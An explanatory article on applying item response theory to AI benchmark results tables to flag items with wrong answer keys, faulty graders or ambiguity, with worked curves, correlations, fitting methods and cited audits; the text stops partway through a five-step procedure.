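# Finding defective grading in benchmarks and training environments with item response theory

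## Results tables, item curves and grading defects

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate a test taker's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability and a few properties of the question. It grew out of exams for people. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare AI models, including to find questions that are graded incorrectly.

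Faulty questions can change the outcome of a comparison. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K before the faulty questions were revised, and second from the top afterwards. Checking every question by hand is rarely practical. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and a reviewer who suspects the marking has to read the models' answers as well as the question and its answer key. Reviewers can use item response theory to decide which questions to check first.

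### One wrong key

In one GSM8K question, Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer, or 10. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie's first-game score, or 4. Sasha's total is 18, but the answer key gives 14, her score from the first game alone. A model that forgets the second game therefore gets the point, and one that correctly picks 18 does not. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the error in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, which had inherited the key unchanged.

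Suppose someone has only a record of which models were marked correct on a question, without the question or its answer key. One model's failure isn't evidence of anything, but a pattern across many models might be. If the models that do best on all the other questions consistently fail this one while some weak models pass, either the strong models share a weakness or the grading is wrong.

An *item* is one question or task together with the key or grader that scores it. The definition includes the scoring because the basketball question is worded well but its key is wrong. An item can also be an *environment*, which is a task with a setting to act in and a program or model that turns the outcome into a reward, as in reinforcement learning. The *panel* is the set of models under study. A *results table* has a row for each model in the panel and a column for each item, with a 1 for a pass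 and a 0 for a fail. Truong and colleagues worked with nine such tables, each with 40 to 91 models and 252 to 5,693 items.

### The item curve

Item response theory gives each model a single number, its *ability*, written θ. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Land and Bikel set the panel's average ability to about 0 and its standard deviation to about 1. Ability here is relative to one panel and one set of items. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) applied the theory to game-playing systems and warned that a different population of systems may yield different values for every quantity in the item response model.

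Item response theory also makes the strong assumption that nothing about a test taker except one number, ability, affects the chance of a correct answer. Livingston (2020) calls this the theory's main assumption in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, a primer from the Educational Testing Service. Livingston's example of a test that breaks it, though perhaps not badly enough to matter, is a history test with questions on government, technology and the arts. A benchmark that mixes chemistry with programming may have the same problem.

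The *item curve* gives the chance of passing an item at each level of ability. Its two-parameter form is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameter b is the item's *difficulty*, the ability at which a model passes half the time. Raising b shifts the curve towards higher ability. The parameter a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around b. When a is near zero the curve is almost flat, and when a is negative the curve falls, so stronger models pass less often.

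The four-parameter form adds a floor and a ceiling:

P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The lower asymptote c is the chance that a very weak model passes, roughly one in four on a multiple-choice item with four options. The *upper asymptote* d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes. At θ = b the curve is midway between c and d. With c = 0 and d = 1, the formula reduces to the two-parameter one. The following values all use b = 1.

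| a | c | d | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% | 22% | 13% | 3% |

The curves in the third and fifth rows both fall with ability, the third because a is negative and the fifth because the ceiling lies below the floor while a is positive. Which of these a study reports depends on how it constrains the fit. Land and Bikel keep a positive and let the ceiling, d, drop below the floor. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) also kept a above zero, but fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models. In such a fit, a falling item can only come out as nearly flat, and many of the items with low discrimination had wrong labels.

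Allan Birnbaum published the two-parameter curve in 1968 for tests taken by people. *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) added the ceiling d, which allows for careless slips by able students. The ceiling improved the fit in only two of their four data sets and generally left the estimates of students' abilities unchanged, but their aim was to score students, whereas the aim here is to find defects in the items.

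### Eight models by hand

The *item-rest correlation* is simpler to compute than a full fit and carries much of the same information. It is the correlation between passing an item and the score on all the other items. It runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the models that pass the item also tend to do well on the others. Universities have long computed it for their examinations. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* advises teaching staff to examine any item with a negative value, because the answer key may be wrong and students who knew the material may have received no credit for a correct answer. Truong and colleagues use the item-total correlation, which includes the item itself in the total. With hundreds of items, the difference between the two correlations is slight.

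In this example, we rank eight models by their score on all items except the one being examined, from 1 for the weakest to 8 for the strongest. For simplicity, we use the same ranking for each of three items.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.76 |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
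| Item C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When an item's results are zeros and ones, their correlation with the models' ranks is the average rank of the models that passed minus the average rank of those that failed, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the standard deviation of the ranks, where p is the share of models that passed. The models ranked 4, 6, 7 and 8 passed item A, and their average rank is 6.25. The other four average 2.75, so the difference is 3.5. Half the models passed, so the square root is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the ranks 1 to 8 is 2.29. The correlation is therefore 3.5 × 0.5 / 2.29 = 0.76. For item B the two averages are swapped, so the correlation is −0.76. For item C both averages are 4.5, so the correlation is zero.

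All three items have a pass rate of 50%, so you can tell them apart only by looking at who passed each one.

Item B is item A with its scoring reversed. Swapping passes and fails on the two-parameter curve changes the sign of a and leaves b unchanged, because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x). An answer key that marks the wrong option as correct reverses a two-option item in exactly this way. With four options, it reverses the scoring only partly, because a model that misses the right answer may pick any of three wrong ones, and only one of them earns the point.

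Item C is harder to interpret. Its passes are unrelated to ability, which could be due to an ambiguous question, an erratic grader, a sound question that tests some unrelated skill, or luck. Luck matters a good deal with only eight models. There are 70 ways for four of the eight to pass, and two of them give a correlation of −0.76 or lower, so an item that four models pass for reasons unrelated to ability has a 1 in 35 chance of looking at least as bad as item B. A thousand such items would produce about 29 false alarms.

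Truong and colleagues prove that a sound item correlates positively with the other items if the total score captures everything about a model that affects its answers.

### Kinds of grading defect

A *grading defect* is a wrong key, a faulty grader or an ambiguity that makes the recorded pass or fail unreliable.

Wrong answer keys are the simplest grading defect. Besides the basketball item, Land and Bikel found a GSM8K question about two neighbours who each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, which would be right if one neighbour ate only one apple a day. The multiple-choice version does not include 240 as an option.

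A grader can also reject correct answers when the answer key is right. Truong and colleagues cite a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream where the automatic grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, even though the question gives prices with two decimals. In programming benchmarks, the grader is usually a set of hidden tests, which can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail at the import. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details, as in this example, and in a further 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description did not request. Because OpenAI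 chose tasks that o3 tended to fail, these percentages do not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

The opposite fault is a grader that accepts wrong answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, lists tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and a pipeline of AI agents did so in 4.1%, so even careful inspection does not settle how common the fault is. A lenient grader can also lead to a wrong answer key in a later benchmark that uses its results. Land and Bikel found a JavaScript program that should return two counts but returns only the second. It passed its unit tests, and a benchmark for judging answers then recorded it as the better of two programs.

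When a question is ambiguous, no answer key is clearly correct. In one GSM8K item, a man hires a carriage from 5 to 9 in the evening. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and each later hour is "twice the cost". If that means twice the price of the first paid hour, the bill is 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, which is the key. If the price doubles every hour, the bill is 15 + 30 + 60 = $105, which is what every frontier reasoning model in Land and Bikel's panel answered. The arithmetic is easy under either reading, so a model's score on this item depends on which reading it chose.

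None of this applies to an item that is merely very hard or very easy. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes, the item-rest correlation tends to be low, and the University of Washington guide cautions that a test may need such items anyway to cover its subject. The item's curve helps distinguish them from defective items. A sound but hard item has a high difficulty, b, and a ceiling, d, near 1, and its few passes come mostly from the strongest models in the panel. In Land and Bikel's fits, items with wrong labels had unusually low d but ordinary difficulties. But d can also be low because an item is too hard for even the best models in the panel, and the curve can't distinguish that case from a defect.

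If every model passes an item, or every model fails it, its column in the results table is constant, so there is no curve to fit and the correlation is undefined. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most were easy, but on 27 the models unanimously disagreed with the key. After reading these, the two researchers judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective. Items that every model fails are therefore worth examining, but they need a separate check.

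### Flags

A *flag* marks an item for review because of its response pattern, without declaring the item wrong. Baker (2001) explains in *The Basics of Item Response Theory* that difficulty and discrimination describe the shape of a curve but do not show whether the item measures the ability in question. Several causes can also produce the same shape. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, which deals with computer-adaptive tests for people, notes that testers often interpret a low pass rate combined with a negative correlation as a wrong key, although ambiguity or a second correct answer can also produce this pattern. Land and Bikel write that a high value of their own score "identifies a review queue and not a relabeling".

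The queue is worth a reviewer's time only if enough of the flagged items are defective. The usual measure is *precision at k*, the share of the k most suspicious items that prove defective. If a reviewer checks the top 50 items and finds that 30 are defective, precision at 50 is 60%.

It also depends on how many models the panel must contain. For tests taken by people, Livingston says most experts would accept 250 responses per item as a minimum for two-parameter curves, though many would ask for more. Land and Bikel had 114 models after leaving out those whose answers nearly duplicated another model's. Truong and colleagues had fewer than 100 for every benchmark. They point out that many language models share training data and architecture, so 90 models may provide much less independent evidence than 90 students would.

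## Why a grading defect changes an item's curve

Most benchmarks publish one total score per model, and readers treat that total as a summary of what the model can do. Truong and colleagues start from this practice in their proof that sound items correlate positively. Grading defects disturb this correlation in ways that are predictable with simple algebra.

### From a total score to rising curves

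The total is a *sufficient statistic* for ability if, once you know a model's total, you learn nothing more about its ability from which items it passed. Truong and colleagues also assume that items are independent given ability, meaning that among models of equal ability, passing one item is unrelated to passing another.

Consider two models whose results differ on only two items, j and k. One model passed j and failed k, and the other did the reverse. Their totals are equal, so if the total is sufficient, neither pattern of results can be better evidence of high ability than the other. The ratio of the two patterns' probabilities must then be the same at every ability. Independence lets all the other items cancel out of this ratio, which leaves

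[P_j / (1 − P_j)] ÷ [P_k / (1 − P_k)] = constant.

P / (1 − P) is the odds of passing, so the odds on item j are a fixed multiple of the odds on item k. If the multiple is 1/4, a model with a 50% chance of passing k has odds of 1 on k and 1/4 on j, which is a 20% chance of passing j. A stronger model with an 80% chance of passing k has odds of 4 on k and 1 on j, which is a 50% chance of passing j.

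On a logarithmic scale, a fixed multiple becomes a fixed distance. If the log-odds of passing some reference item serve as the ability scale, every item has the curve

P_j(θ) = σ(θ − b_j).

This is the *Rasch model*, the two-parameter curve with a = 1 for every item. Items can differ in difficulty but not in steepness, and every curve rises. (An earlier lemma in the paper contains a step that would make all items equally difficult as well. The derivation above does not need it.)

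The positive correlations follow from a standard decomposition. Write X_j for the result on item j, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Across the panel,

Cov(X_j, X_k) = Cov(P_j(θ), P_k(θ)) + E[Cov(X_j, X_k | θ)].

The last term is the average covariance among models of equal ability, which is zero by independence. The first term is the covariance of two increasing functions of ability, which cannot be negative. An item's covariance with the total is the sum of its covariances with all the items, including itself, so it is positive.

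These correlations can be small even when nothing is wrong. Suppose half the panel has θ = −1, half has θ = 1, and every item has b = 0. The weaker half passes each item 27% of the time and the stronger half 73%. Any two items then correlate at only 0.21. The item-rest correlation is higher, about 0.46 if there are hundreds of other items, because the rest score separates the two halves almost perfectly.

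Few benchmarks satisfy the Rasch model. A multiple-choice item with a guessing floor of 25% violates it, and so does any set of items that differ in steepness. But correlations between items are non-negative under much weaker assumptions. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) lists four assumptions behind most item response models: a single ability, independence given ability, rising curves and a correctly specified formula for the curve. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, proved that the first three are enough to make covariances between items non-negative.

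A correlation reliably below zero is therefore evidence that at least one of those three assumptions fails. Defective grading can break the assumption that curves rise. A correlation that is merely low is weaker evidence, since a sound item may also have a shallow curve.

### Graders that make random errors

Let P(θ) now stand for the chance that a model's answer is actually right, and Q(θ) for the chance that the grader records a pass. The grader passes a share f of wrong answers and fails a share g of right ones. If those shares are the same for all models, then

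Q = (1 − g)P + f(1 − P) = f + (1 − f − g)P.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning, uses the same formula. The factor 1 − f − g is *Youden's index*, J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

If P is a two-parameter curve, Q is a four-parameter curve with floor c = f and ceiling d = 1 − g. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) gives the maximum slope of a four-parameter curve as a(d − c)/4, so the errors change the maximum slope from a/4 to J × a/4. They also multiply the item's covariance with every other item by J. The curve still rises if f + g is below 1, is flat if it equals 1, and falls if it exceeds 1.

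Real graders can be poor and still meet that condition. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based grader that failed 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and passed no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a strong language model had judged correct. The table applies these rates to a weak model that answers an item correctly 20% of the time and a strong model that does so 80% of the time. It assumes that the *General-Reasoner* grader passes no wrong answers, and its last row is invented.

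| Grader | f | g | J | Weak model passes | Strong model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 20% | 80% |
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 18% | 72% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 44% | 74% |
| Rules, *General-Reasoner* | 0% | 77.8% | 0.22 | 4% | 18% |
| Worse than chance | 60% | 70% | −0.30 | 54% | 36% |

Only the invented grader reverses the order of the two models. The language-model grader halves the gap between them. In the earlier panel, with half the models at θ = −1 and half at θ = 1, that would lower an item's item-rest correlation from 0.46 to 0.24. A reviewer who looks only for negative correlations would miss the language-model grader and even the one from *General-Reasoner*.

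The same threshold appears when developers use a noisy grader to train a model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that training reduces wrong answers when J is above zero and increases them when J is below zero. Its experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise found the same threshold. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a weak but usable set of software tests has a J well above zero. Leniency of that kind should flatten an item's curve without reversing it.

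Items with the same J can have different curves. With f = 0.4 and g = 0, the chance of a recorded pass climbs from 40% to 100% as ability rises. With f = 0 and g = 0.4, it climbs from 0% to 60%. J is 0.6 in both cases, but a search for low ceilings would find only the second grader, which rejects right answers. The results table also can't show whether the grader or the model being tested made the mistakes, because a lenient grader produces the same floor as guessing, and a strict grader produces the same ceiling as careless slips.

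### Wrong keys

A wrong key is a grader that fails every right answer, so g = 1 and J = −f. The formula becomes

Q = f(1 − P).

How clearly the curve reverses depends on f, the share of wrong answers that happen to match the key.

With two options, f = 1 and Q = 1 − P. For a two-parameter curve, Q = σ(−a(θ − b)), the same reversal as in item B. But on a two-parameter curve, very weak models are almost always wrong. If they guess instead, P starts at 50%, and the curve under the wrong key falls from 50% to 0%.

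If an item has four options and the models that miss the right answer pick at random among the other three, f is one third. As P rises from 25% to 100%, Q falls from 25% to 0%, so the reversed curve is a third as steep as the curve under the right key. With n options the ratio is 1/(n − 1), so on a ten-option item the reversed curve would be a ninth as steep.

Wrong answers are rarely spread so evenly. In the basketball item, the key matched the total a model gets by leaving out the second game. If 80% of wrong answers on a four-option item match the key, the curve falls from 60% to 0%, which is much easier to detect. If the key is a wrong option that hardly any model chooses, the curve is close to zero throughout.

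That last case is typical of free-response items. A model can be wrong in many ways, and few of its wrong answers will match a key that came from, say, a typing error. Almost all models therefore fail the item, whatever their ability, so its curve is flat and its correlation with the other items is close to zero or undefined. The exception is when the key contains a common mistake, because weak models then earn points by making it.

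The next table shows these curves for a = 2 and b = 0. The free-response row with a wrong key assumes that 2% of wrong answers match that key.

| Item | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, right key | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| Two options, wrong key | 49% | 44% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Four options, right key | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Four options, wrong key | 25% | 22% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
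| Four options, key on a tempting wrong answer | 59% | 53% | 30% | 7% | 1% |
| Free response, right key | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Free response, wrong key | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the four-parameter formula, the ordinary four-option item with a wrong key has c = 0.25 and a ceiling of d = 0, with the same a and b as before. This is why Land and Bikel look for low ceilings. They point out that a two- or three-parameter fit fixes the ceiling at 1, so it can only represent strong models' failures as high difficulty or weak discrimination, which sound items can also have.

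Ambiguous items can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose the chance of solving an item under either reading is σ(2θ), but the chance of choosing the reading that the answer key assumes falls with ability, as σ(−2(θ − 1)). The chance of a recorded pass is the product of the two, which is 12% at θ = −1, peaks at 53% at θ = 0.5 and returns to 12% at θ = 2. In a panel spread evenly around the peak, the correlation between passing and ability is zero, even though the curve is far from flat. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists this pattern, in which middling models outperform the best ones, as a sign of a bad item and attributes it to ambiguity or faulty grading.

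### Errors that depend on ability

Constant error rates are a convenient assumption, but strong and weak models write different kinds of answers. If f and g vary with ability, the slope of the recorded curve is

Q′ = (1 − f − g)P′ + f′(1 − P) − g′P,

where a prime marks the rate of change with ability. The first term is the shrunken slope from before. The other two come from the changes in the grader's errors. A rising rate of false fails pushes the curve down, and a rising rate of false passes pushes it up, so the curve can now fall even if f + g never comes near 1.

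Rule-based graders of mathematics reject a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested these graders on answers to questions from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's judgements as the reference. One popular grader accepted 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a clearly higher share from weaker models. The researchers attribute this to complex questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules tend to misjudge.

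An average difference of this size would not reverse a typical item's curve. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and the grader rejects 2% of its correct answers, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the grader rejects 8% of its correct answers. The recorded pass rates are 59% and 83%. The strong model would score below the weak one only if the grader rejected more than about 35% of the strong model's correct answers.

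On a single item, though, the rejection rate can be far higher than the average. The grader rejected the popsicle price when it was written as $7.00 but accepted $7. If all the strong models wrote $7.00 and all the weak ones wrote $7, g would rise from 0 for the weak models to 1 for the strong ones, and the strong models would fail every time despite correct arithmetic.

Lenient grading can make a defective item look excellent. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge solutions without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise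 consistent argument.

These figures correspond to false-pass rates of 32% and 83%. Imagine an item that both models answer correctly 20% of the time, so that it does not separate them at all. Ignoring false fails, the recorded pass rates would be

- 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 46% for the weaker model
- 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 86% for the stronger one.

The grader has created a gap of 40 percentage points. A fitted curve would show high discrimination, which reviewers normally take as a sign of a good item. Coding tasks have the same problem when a capable model can pass the tests with an incomplete fix.

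A grader's error rate may also differ from item to item. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that also had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Such a grader would most lower the ceilings of the hardest items, which are already difficult to estimate because few models get those items right.

### Several abilities

So far, only the grading has varied. The inference from a falling curve to a defect can also fail because the models differ in more than one ability. For this case, Truong and colleagues use the curve

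P_j = σ(λ_jᵀθ − z_j),

where θ is now a list of abilities, λ_j is a list of *loadings* that give each ability's weight on item j, and z_j sets the difficulty. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the abilities across the panel, the covariance between items j and k has approximately the same sign as

λ_jᵀ Σ λ_k.

If all the loadings are zero or positive, and no two abilities are negatively correlated, this number cannot be negative. Several abilities can therefore make sound items look reversed only if some loadings are negative, or if the models in the panel that are better at one skill tend to be worse at another. A loading is negative when being better at a skill makes a correct answer less likely. For example, a model that remembers a famous riddle well may wrongly give the standard answer to a version with one detail changed.

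Trade-offs between abilities matter most for the subject with fewer items. Suppose a benchmark has 90 programming items and 10 chemistry items, each loading on its own subject with weight 1, and the items are otherwise alike. Suppose also that both abilities have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.4. A chemistry item's covariance with the other items is then proportional to 9 × 1 + 90 × (−0.4) = −27, while a programming item's is proportional to 89 × 1 + 10 × (−0.4) = 85. All ten chemistry items would look defective, though none is. If the covariance between the abilities were −0.05, the chemistry figure would be +4.5 and the problem would disappear.

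How well a single ability describes language models is an open question. Hardy and colleagues hypothesise that one ability dominates because the models share a basic training objective, predicting Internet text. Land and Bikel's results suggest that this is roughly right but incomplete. They estimated separate abilities for different parts of their data and found that reward models, which developers train to score answers by human preference, did relatively well on preference benchmarks and relatively badly on factual ones. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1. Deviations of that size could make a weak positive correlation negative, but would seldom do so to a strong one.

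*Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* argues that all curves should rise, because when a single-ability model fits better with a falling curve, the improvement probably comes only from combining several abilities into one. That rule is reasonable for scoring people on a test whose keys are correct. In a search for wrong keys, it would suppress the falling curves that reviewers want to find.

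An item's pass rate can fall as ability rises even when the test measures only one ability and the key is correct. Land and Bikel describe items on which weak models answer almost at random while stronger ones converge on the same plausible wrong option. With four options, the pass rate starts near 25% and drops towards zero, just as it does when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel conclude that the response data cannot distinguish the two cases.

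### Defects that most items share

All of this takes the ability scale as given, but the scale comes from the same results table as the flags. The two-parameter formula does not determine which end of the scale means higher ability, because changing the signs of a, θ and b together leaves a(θ − b) and every predicted pass rate the same. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) resolves the same symmetry in a related model by assuming that discrimination is more often positive than negative.

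That assumption is safe while defects are rare. Take 100 two-option items that are alike except that 20 have reversed keys, and let v be the covariance between two sound items. A reversed item has covariance −v with each of the 80 sound items and +v with each of the other 19 reversed items, because the curves of reversed items all fall. Its covariances sum to −61v, while those of a sound item sum to +59v, so the signs separate the two groups correctly. If 60 keys are reversed, the sums become +19v for a reversed item and −21v for a sound one, so the 40 sound items are flagged instead.

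No serious benchmark has most of its keys reversed, but a single grader often marks every item, so one defect in it can affect most of them. Suppose a strong model answers correctly 95% of the time and a weaker one 80% of the time, and the grader rejects 40% of the strong model's correct numerical answers because of how the model writes decimals. The recorded pass rates on numerical items are then 57% and 80%. If most items are numerical, the fit will rank the weaker model higher, and the few items with verbal answers, which the strong model still passes 95% of the time, will appear to be reversed.

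Something similar happened with GSM8K. When Truong and colleagues had the first 100 questions checked, about 30 were invalid, and 93.3% of those faults were in the grading. Before the revision, DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom, which shows how far such faults can distort an ability estimate.

Land and Bikel reduce the risk by estimating ability only from items whose results agree with the overall ordering of the models. They required a correlation above 0.2 between passing an item and accuracy on the rest of its subset, which kept 16,300 of 19,164 items. This stops a minority of bad items from distorting the scale. But if the majority share a defect, the overall ordering is wrong, and the filter will keep the defective items and discard the sound ones.

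## From a results table to a ranked review list

A reviewer can rank items by how suspicious they look, either by fitting a curve to each one and looking at its shape or by computing a statistic directly from the passes and fails. Most of these procedures need only the results table, so benchmark maintainers can reuse results others have published.

### The two-parameter fit

Write y for the result of one model on one item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P for the chance of a pass under the item's curve. The log-likelihood of the table is

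ℓ = Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)],

summed over all models and items. A pass lowers ℓ by 0.11 if its predicted chance was 90%, and by 2.30 if it was 10%. Fitting means choosing a θ for every model and an a and b for every item so that ℓ is as high as possible.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to do this. They rewrite a(θ − b) as aθ + k, where k = −ab is the log-odds of a pass at θ = 0. From rough starting values, the algorithm repeats three steps until the estimates stop changing:

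1. Hold the items' a and k fixed and find the best θ for each model.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best a and k for each item. This is an ordinary logistic regression of the item's results on ability.
3. Shift and rescale the abilities to a standard mean and spread.

The third step is necessary because the results cannot determine the scale. Replacing θ by (θ − m)/s, a by sa and k by k + am leaves every aθ + k unchanged, so the predicted pass rates stay the same. Land and Bikel keep the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1 by adding a penalty, 10 × (mean² + (standard deviation − 1)²), to the quantity they minimise. Values of a from two studies may not be comparable even if both use this scale. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, multiply a by 1.702 inside the curve, so their a = 1 corresponds to a = 1.702 in the formula used here.

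The product aθ contains two unknowns, so the likelihood can have several local peaks, and the algorithm may converge to one that isn't the highest. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, ℓ keeps rising as a grows, so a has no finite best value for that item. Analysts prevent this with bounds on the parameters or with priors, which are probability distributions, set before the fit, that make extreme values less plausible. The fewer models there are, the more the estimates depend on these choices.

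### Other estimators

*Marginal maximum likelihood* does not estimate the abilities and the items together. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution f, usually a normal one, and averages over it:

L = Π_models ∫ [Π_items P^y (1 − P)^(1 − y)] f(θ) dθ.

The likelihood then depends only on the item parameters, and each model's ability can be estimated afterwards. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of ability values. Hardy and colleagues fitted two-parameter curves in 5 to 25 seconds per benchmark with mirt, a standard package for the statistics language R. It is reasonable to assume that ability is normally distributed in a large group of students, but a panel of models may consist of a cluster of small open models and a cluster of frontier ones. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption among the weaknesses of traditional fits.

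*Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws many plausible sets of parameter values, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each parameter is. Hofmann and colleagues used it with hierarchical priors, whose centre and spread are estimated from the data. These priors pull the estimates for poorly measured items towards those of the average item. They fitted each of six benchmarks separately because this worked better than using a single ability scale for all six or models with several abilities. *Variational inference* approximates the same distribution of plausible values with a simpler one, fitted by optimisation. It is usually faster but can understate the uncertainty.

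Neural networks can also produce the estimates. In PSN-IRT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, one network takes a model's identifier and outputs θ, and another takes an item's identifier and outputs a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula combines these into a chance of passing, and training adjusts both networks to raise the likelihood of the observed results. The networks do not receive the text of the questions, so their only evidence about an item is its column of results. Replacing the item identifiers with numerical representations of the questions' text made predictions of held-out results slightly worse. The study's table had 41,871 items but only 12 models, so each item had at most 12 results, too few to determine its four parameters.

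### Slopes forced above zero

Many programs allow only positive values of a, so a reversed item can only come out as nearly flat. Hofmann and colleagues and Takayama and Shimizu both define a as positive.

The table shows the best two-parameter fit, with and without the restriction, for the three items from the earlier example with eight models. It also gives the log-likelihood per model. The models' abilities are set to −1.5, −1.1, −0.7, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5, from weakest to strongest.

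| Item | Results, weakest to strongest | Any a | Log-likelihood | a above 0 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 3.0 | −0.30 | 3.0 | −0.30 |
| B | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | −3.0 | −0.30 | near 0 | −0.69 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 | −0.69 | near 0 | −0.69 |

If a program doesn't allow negative slopes, it fits the same curve, flat at 50%, to the reversed item B and the patternless item C. Sorting by a would still put both near the top of the list, but the reviewer couldn't tell that B is more suspicious. A program that allows negative slopes distinguishes them, provided that some other rule sets which end of the scale means higher ability.

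Flat curves also make b unreliable, because b = −k/a. Suppose 60% of models pass an item regardless of ability. Then k is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the fitted a is 0.1, b is −4.1. If a is 0.01, b is −41, and if a is −0.01, b is +41. The estimated difficulty jumps from one extreme to the other while the curve stays at about 60% throughout the panel. The standard error of b also becomes large when a is near zero, because Takayama and Shimizu's formula divides the error in k by the slope. An error of 0.2 in k contributes 0.1 to the error in b when a = 2, but 2 when a = 0.1. A reviewer should therefore ignore the difficulty of any item whose curve is nearly flat.

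### Rising against falling curves

Land and Bikel keep the discrimination parameter, *a*, positive and use the ceiling, *d*, to look for defects. Their data set has 20,986 items from 32 subsets of seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are factual: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH. In the other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), each item has a request and two or four candidate responses, and the key gives the best one. The 114 models in the panel date from 2023 to 2026, and six are reward models. No two models have pass-fail records that correlate at 0.8 or more.

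The procedure has five steps.

1. Remove items that cannot be fitted. The researchers dropped 137 items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied with another, and the 1,685 on which all generative models agreed. This left 19,164.
2. Estimate the abilities from the 16,300 items that pass the filter described earlier, a correlation above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the subset. For these items, fix c at the chance rate of one half or one quarter and d at 1. Then fit one θ per model, one b per item and one a per subset.
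3. Freeze the abilities and return to all 19,164 items.
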